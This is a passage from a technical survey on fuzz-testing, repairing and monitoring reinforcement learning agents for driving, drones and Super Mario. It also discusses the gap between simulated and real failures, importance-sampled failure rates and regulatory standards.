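The program also has to decide how often to use these starts instead of ordinary ones. It divides the rewards from recent episodes by the highest of them and calculates the average change from one episode to the next, $\Delta$. The probability of starting from a weak state is

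$$p^* = \alpha(1 - \Delta),$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.5 in most tasks. For example, rewards of 200, 190, 200 and 180 give changes of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, so $\Delta$ is about 0.07 and 47% of episodes start from a weak state. If the rewards swing between 200, 50, 180 and 20, $\Delta$ rises to 0.73 and the share falls to 13%. An agent whose performance is still erratic therefore spends most of its time on ordinary starts.

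Eniser and colleagues compared this with standard training in six simple tasks, with five runs each. To avoid crediting the method for producing an agent that was better or worse overall, they compared agents that earned similar rewards:

| Task | Effect on the number of weak states |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, Highway | Clear reduction |
| Go To Object, Dynamic Obstacle | Slight reduction |
| Intersection, BipedalWalker | Mixed |

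In Intersection, a simplified driving task, some groups of agents had more weak states than under standard training. The method also produced high-reward agents slightly less often, though the best agents still reached the top scores. The paper suggests that in hard tasks the agent may forget the ordinary starts while it practises the difficult ones, then forget the difficult ones when it returns to the ordinary ones. If testing finds only a few weak states, the agent may also learn those cases without improving elsewhere. For this reason, the team lowered $\alpha$ to 0.35 in Go To Object.

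The evaluation has the same flaw as testing a repair with the original fuzzer. The starting states for training and the final count of weak states came from the same pool, so part of the improvement could come from memorising those starting states. Testing on a second pool, kept out of training, would show whether it does.

### Learning from successful attempts

An agent may not find a way out of a difficult situation by itself, even with practice. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) give the agent successful runs as demonstrations. Most of the team also worked on the Super Mario tests described earlier. To produce the runs, they use the same search to find one route through a level and the same genetic algorithm to try variations on it for 5,000 episodes.

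To repair an agent, the program does the following:

1. Test the agent at dangerous points on the original route and note where it dies.
2. Collect the parts of the demonstrations that pass close to those points.
3. Train on a mixture of these and the agent's own recent play. The share of demonstrations rises gradually from zero to half, so that the training data doesn't change abruptly.
4. Let the agent play 5,000 more episodes while it continues to learn from both.
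5. Test again, and repeat if it still fails.

During training, an extra term raises the agent's estimate for the demonstrated action above its estimates for the alternatives, which provides the information missing from a failing transition.

Tappler and colleagues repaired an agent on each of two Super Mario levels and compared the results with those of training the same agent for longer. They gave each method 15,000 extra episodes, including any spent on fuzzing.

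On Level 3, longer training improved neither safety nor reward. The first repair reduced the share of failed tests almost to zero, but the agent still earned little reward because it kept dying at a point that no test covered. After the team added demonstrations near that point and changed some settings, the second repair raised the reward while keeping failed tests rare.

On Level 4, the first repair made the agent less safe overall. It fixed most of the original failures but caused others elsewhere in the level. The second repair fixed nearly all of them, leaving one test that still failed in three of five runs. Longer training also made this agent less safe, even though dying reduced its reward.

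The team also repaired an agent that crosses a grid of rooms while avoiding lava. According to the text, failures fell from 16% of tests to 0.62%. The chart's axis ends at 3%, so 16% may be a misprint for 1.6%. In that case, the repair removed about 61% of the failures instead of 96%.

For tasks such as BipedalWalker and CARLA, demonstrations may already be available. Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second agent completes the same test case, so every valid failure comes with a recording of a successful attempt. Their retraining method uses only the failed attempt. A natural next experiment would be to train on both.

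Robotics researchers are also automating this step. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), a coding agent reviews a robot's failures and writes a program that finishes the task from the same starting states. If the program fails, the coding agent compares the video with its plan and revises the code.

### Monitors that watch the agent

MDPFuzz builds its monitor from neuron activations, the values inside the agent's network as it processes a state. It groups activations from normal and failing episodes into clusters. The monitor reports abnormal behaviour when a new activation is too far from the normal clusters.

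They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen abnormal example a higher danger score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5. The monitor scored between 0.95 and 0.97 for ACAS Xu, Coop Navi and BipedalWalker, but only 0.78 and 0.79 for the two driving agents in CARLA, where it ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. All these scores may be too high, because the team divided its 6,000 examples at random, so nearly identical moments from one episode could appear in both the training and test data.

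Kang and colleagues' classifier uses the observations and actions from 25 consecutive steps, so it needs no access to the agent's network. For failing episodes they used the last 25 steps before the fall, and for successful ones 25 consecutive steps chosen at random. They trained a separate classifier on each method's failures and tested it on the failures from all six methods. Accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 100% and exceeded 95% in 27 of the 36 combinations. The false alarm rate was mostly below 1% and never above 5.16%.

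The accuracy is high partly because 70% of the samples were normal. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 70%. The classifier trained on QDFuzz's failures scored 93.5% on CureFuzz's with no false alarms, so all its errors were missed failures. If 30% of those test samples were failures, it missed 6.5 of every 30 failures, or more than one in five.

#### Why most alarms can be false

Failures are far rarer in normal use than in the monitor's test data. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe episodes. In 1,000 episodes of BipedalWalker, about 16 end in failure:

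| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 16 failing episodes | 15 | 1 |
| 984 safe episodes | 49 | 935 |

Only 15 of the 64 alarms are real, or about one in four. In general, if $f$ is the agent's failure rate, $d$ the share of failures detected and $a$ the false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{d f}{d f + a(1 - f)}.$$

Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.24%, a typical figure in Kang and colleagues' results, would make about 86% of alarms real. But that share falls as the agent gets safer. If the agent failed only once in 10,000 episodes, about one in 26 of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

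That calculation also assumes one check per episode. A monitor in use would check continuously, and a 300-step episode contains 276 stretches of 25 steps. If each stretch had an independent 0.24% chance of a false alarm, 48% of safe episodes would have at least one. The stretches overlap, so the true figure should be lower, but a false alarm rate for isolated samples can still badly understate how often the monitor would interrupt the agent. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the warning.

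#### How much warning there is

BipedalWalker runs at 50 steps per simulated second, so 25 steps cover half a second. The classifier receives all 25 steps, up to the fall. By the final steps the robot is probably already toppling, which is much easier to recognise than to predict. The published accuracy therefore shows that the monitor can distinguish a fall from normal walking, but not that it can give a useful warning.

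How early a warning must come depends on what the agent can do in response. In the street example, a car travelling at 10 metres a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes two seconds and 10 metres to stop. At ten decisions a second, the alarm has to come at least 20 steps before the collision. To check whether it can come that early, a tester could end each failing sample 20 steps earlier and measure how far the accuracy drops.

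A warning that comes too late to prevent a failure can still be useful if the robot can try again, which a car that has hit someone cannot do. *FAR* (2026) describes a gripper that pushed a can away while trying to pick it up. The method identified the moment of contact as the likely cause and updated the robot's policy, and the second attempt succeeded.

Retraining the agent can also make its monitor unreliable. A monitor based on neuron activations learned what was normal for the old weights, and one based on observations and actions learned how the old agent failed. If retraining replaces most of the old failures with new ones, as it did in the 1,000 random cases, the developer needs to retest the monitor on the new agent's failures.

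## What failures in simulation show about real vehicles and drones

A developer who retrains an agent on its simulated failures assumes that they would also happen outside the simulator. Suppose a fuzzer reports that a driving agent collides when a neighbouring car starts 11.0 metres ahead and cuts in. A reader could take this to mean any of the following:

- The agent collides in this simulated case.
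- The same agent in a real car would collide in the same situation on a real street.
- Collisions like this one happen at a certain rate, such as once in 10,000 drives.

If a fuzzer finds that a driving agent collides when another car cuts in, this shows only that the agent fails in that simulated case, and the collision should recur on replay to confirm it. Whether a real car would collide depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the details that cause the collision. How often such collisions would happen on real roads depends on how often drivers cut in that way, which a fuzzer doesn't measure.

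A simulator can hide a failure that would happen in reality, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call false confidence, or produce one that wouldn't, which they call a false alarm. Their paper, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, maps 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Only 61 of them reported more than one kind of measurement, such as comparing both the sensor data and the resulting driving. If a study compares only camera images, testers can't tell from it whether the differences change which tests fail.

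### Where simulators and streets differ

A simulated vehicle may handle differently from the real one. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, gave the same steering commands to a small real car and to a detailed simulation of it. On average, the simulated car's turning radius was about 0.98 metres in either direction, while the real car's was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The team suspects that the simulation was calibrated on right turns. A fuzzer using this simulation could miss collisions caused by the real car's wider left turns.

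Extreme manoeuvres can widen the gap between simulation and reality. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) examines J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face its direction of travel. The simulated car reached 208 degrees a second during the spin, while the real one peaked at 40.

Simulated sensor data also differ from real data. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, reports that engineers describe lighting, shadows and reflections as costly or difficult to reproduce. Roach avoids this problem in CARLA because it drives from the simulator's own map, but a real car would have to build that map from its sensors.

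Timing can also differ, because CARLA's synchronous mode hides any delay in the agent's network. In the street example, a delay of a tenth of a second would move the car another metre, and only 0.4 metres separated late braking from a collision. One of the engineers also warned that a network may behave differently after conversion to run on a vehicle's smaller computer.

Finally, simulated road users don't react as people do. A real driver who sees the agent braking late might abandon a lane change that a simulated driver would complete, which would make the simulated collision a false alarm. Traffic models can also get ordinary driving wrong. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that two standard models produced unnatural patterns of speeds and gaps, even with settings fitted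 to real traffic. A more realistic model may still be wrong around a driverless car, because people might drive differently near one, as *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* points out.

### Replaying failures on real vehicles

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested two driving programs on their small car. One was a neural network that had learned to steer from camera images by imitating recorded drives. The other was a conventional planner that located obstacles by lidar. Across two programs and three courses, half of the six combinations produced no failures in simulation or reality. The other three were:

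| Program and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar planner, same obstacles | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Five failures occurred in simulation and seven in the real world, but none occurred in both. The camera network was trained on real images, so it may have made errors on the simulated ones.

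The team then gave the lidar planner the obstacles' true positions. It completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality, so the real-world failures had come from misjudging where the obstacles were.

In mixed reality, the real car drives round the real track while a computer adds virtual obstacles to its camera and lidar data. Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real-world tests in all three cases. Testers could use this method to replay a simulated collision on a real car with no physical obstacle to hit, although the evidence comes from a few indoor courses.

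Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated tests on a track with a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car turned right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. In simulation, it came too close to the pedestrian in 2% of 1,294 test cases. The team picked two of these failures and five safe cases, then ran all seven on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform.

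The two cases that failed in simulation were unsafe in five of eight track runs, including one collision, compared with one of 15 runs for the other cases. Runs of the failing cases were therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe. With only eight runs, though, the true share of unsafe runs for the failing cases could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths.

The same outcome can also have different causes. In one run, the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. In the next run of the same case, it came too close again, this time because of a planning fault that fixing the detector would not have corrected.

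Drone tests gave a similar result. SaFUZZ, the fuzzer that adds wind and sensor errors during a flight, reported 11 failures, but *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* traces three to mistakes in the oracle. The team replayed six of the remaining eight on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched rapidly between two flight modes, and the pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. The two that didn't recur involved geofences, virtual boundaries that trigger a warning or an automatic response when the drone crosses them. The team suspects the simulator models geofences poorly.

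The team didn't replay the other two failures because it couldn't control GPS conditions outdoors and one test risked crashing the drone. The most dangerous failures are often the hardest to check, so a published recurrence rate may leave them out.

These were faults in programmed flight software. Software that ignores a command in simulation will probably ignore it on a real drone too, whereas a trained agent's failure may depend on distances that the simulator gets wrong by a few centimetres. Four out of six may therefore be too optimistic for trained agents.

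For reinforcement learning agents, the closest evidence comes from comparing simulated and real trials, not from replaying fuzzed failures. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) tested a boat that collects floating waste in 210 simulated trials and 210 matching ones on the water. Two of the 14 test conditions, which both severely disturbed the agent's commands, led to failures in simulation and on the water. The only other failure was one missed approach on the water.

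In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a drone agent reached its goal in 14 of 17 real flights. Both crashes on the densest course happened in cluttered pockets, much like its crashes in simulation. Simulation may therefore show which conditions an agent handles poorly, even if it can't predict the outcome of a particular run.

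Simulation can still make an agent look better than it is. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared robot arms doing the same tasks in simulation and reality. In 57 pairs of runs the arm succeeded only in simulation, and in ten it succeeded only in reality. One reason was that a plastic bin was much lighter in reality than in simulation, so the arm could knock it out of place more easily.

### Useful warnings or wasted effort

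The best reason to act on simulated failures is that other testing misses them. SaFUZZ ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours and found seven faults in how the drone software switched modes. The developers had found only one of them in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. *Fail2Drive* (2026), which presents a set of driving tests in CARLA, argues that stress testing in simulation is necessary because large-scale testing of dangerous situations on real roads is often infeasible. It doesn't claim that its results transfer directly to real roads.

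Failures that occur only in simulation take time to investigate and may lead to harmful repairs. For example, if simulated tyres grip less than real ones, retraining may teach an agent to brake so early that it holds up real traffic.

Checking every failure on a track would take too much staff time. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for a full day to set up one scenario and complete around 25 runs. At that pace, the same team would need about 47 days to run each of MDPFuzz's 291 CARLA failures four times, even if changing the scenario took no extra time. A tester would have to group similar failures and take only a few to the track.

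Repeating each failure in other simulators is an easier first check than testing on a real vehicle or drone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses three simulators and treats a failure that occurs in all of them as a true defect. This should remove many errors specific to one simulator, but all three could share an unrealistic traffic model. The check can also discard a real fault if only one simulator models its cause.

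### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

Even if every simulated failure recurred in reality, the share of test cases that fail would depend heavily on how the tester picks them, as a study of a commercial self-driving truck shows. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the truck's conventional planner in a simulated cut-in. They added errors to the position at which the truck perceived the other vehicle, and chose those errors in three ways:

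| How the errors were chosen | Test runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 0% |
| By a diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |
| By adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

The truck and the scenario were the same throughout, so the 94.6% mainly shows how well the adversary had learned to cause collisions. It caused them with very unlikely errors, even though its reward favoured likely ones.

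The random runs put the failure rate below 0.15% by the $3/n$ rule, but only under the assumed pattern of sensor errors. The team chose that pattern as an upper limit on the errors a sensor should be allowed to make, without measuring a real sensor. The truck also faced a cut-in in every run, so the figure is not a collision rate per mile.

### Reweighting failures by how common they are

Importance sampling lets a tester run dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correct for it. If the tester draws $n$ cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the estimated failure rate is

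$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how common the case is in reality, and $q(x_i)$ is how often the tester's method draws it. A failure in a case that the tester draws 500 times too often counts for only one five-hundredth of a failure.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cases of the street example and groups them by how closely another car cuts in (the values are made up):

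| Gap when the other car cuts in | Share of real drives | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 metres | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 8 to 15 metres | 4.9% | 30% | 0.163 | 6 | 0.98 |
| Over 15 metres, or no cut-in | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 0 | 0 |

The agent failed in 10.6% of the tests, but the weighted failures add up to 1.18. This gives an estimated failure rate of 0.12%, or about one drive in 850. The six failures in the middle group contribute nearly five times as much to the weighted total as the 100 failures in the most dangerous group.

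The estimate also relies heavily on the ordinary drives, where the tests found no failures. Only 200 tests came from this group, so by the $3/n$ rule the agent could still fail in up to 1.5% of ordinary drives. That alone would make the overall rate about 1.4%, twelve times the estimate. Testing mostly dangerous cases gives a reliable overall rate only if the tester has good evidence that the agent rarely fails in the others.

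The tester must also include every kind of case in which the agent can fail, a condition that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) sets out. If the tests never include rain, the estimate is the same as if the agent never failed in rain.

Testers can't apply the formula directly to the results of a fuzzer such as MDPFuzz. Each test case depends on earlier results and a chain of random mutations, so nobody knows $q$. Testers could instead use the fuzzer's failures to decide which conditions to oversample, then draw new cases with known probabilities.

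Feng and colleagues used importance sampling in CARLA and a highway traffic simulator, and one of the two drivers they tested was a reinforcement learning agent. Their main difficulty was that each run's weight is a product of many ratios. If a tester alters ten vehicles' behaviour at each of 100 moments, the weight is the product of 1,000 ratios, and a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

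They therefore let most vehicles drive normally most of the time. At critical moments, a vehicle that could endanger the car under test has its next move sampled from a distribution weighted more heavily toward dangerous moves. A model trained by reinforcement learning estimates how much each possible move would challenge the car. The team reports that this method is as accurate as testing in ordinary simulated traffic and needs several orders of magnitude less testing.

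The team defined normal driving using vehicles recorded in two University of Michigan projects. They used only highway driving at 20 to 40 metres a second, in daylight and on dry roads. They also assumed that drivers choose their moves independently once a second and complete any lane change within that second. The resulting accident rates can't be applied to city streets, wet roads or night driving.

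A drone tester would need similar wind records. Readings from an open airfield could give badly wrong weights for a drone that flies between tall buildings.

### What regulators and standards ask for

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules are built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main requirements as simulated, track and real-world tests, a safety management system, and monitoring of vehicles in use.

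That summary doesn't mention fuzzing or reinforcement learning, or specify how a manufacturer should choose its simulated cases. Fuzzing could help a manufacturer show that it had looked hard for weaknesses. However, S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that testing methods must be credible, so a list of simulated failures wouldn't be enough without evidence that the simulator is accurate.

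The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, take a similar approach. As adopted in 2022, they allow virtual tests if the manufacturer can show that its simulation tools are credible.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any component breaking, such as a planner misjudging a vehicle that cuts in. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues explain in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* that the standard requires scenario-based tests but doesn't suggest a practical way to run them effectively. They add that existing methods tend either to cover many known cases and miss unusual ones, or to find faults in a narrower range of scenarios. Fuzzers face a similar trade-off between testing varied scenarios and finding dangerous ones.

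UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, also calls for a safety case instead of a fixed set of tests. It explicitly addresses machine learning.

The March 2024 edition of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning covers systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, but leaves reinforcement learning for later. It therefore covers the kind of training used for the neural versions of ACAS Xu, but not a drone agent trained by reinforcement learning.
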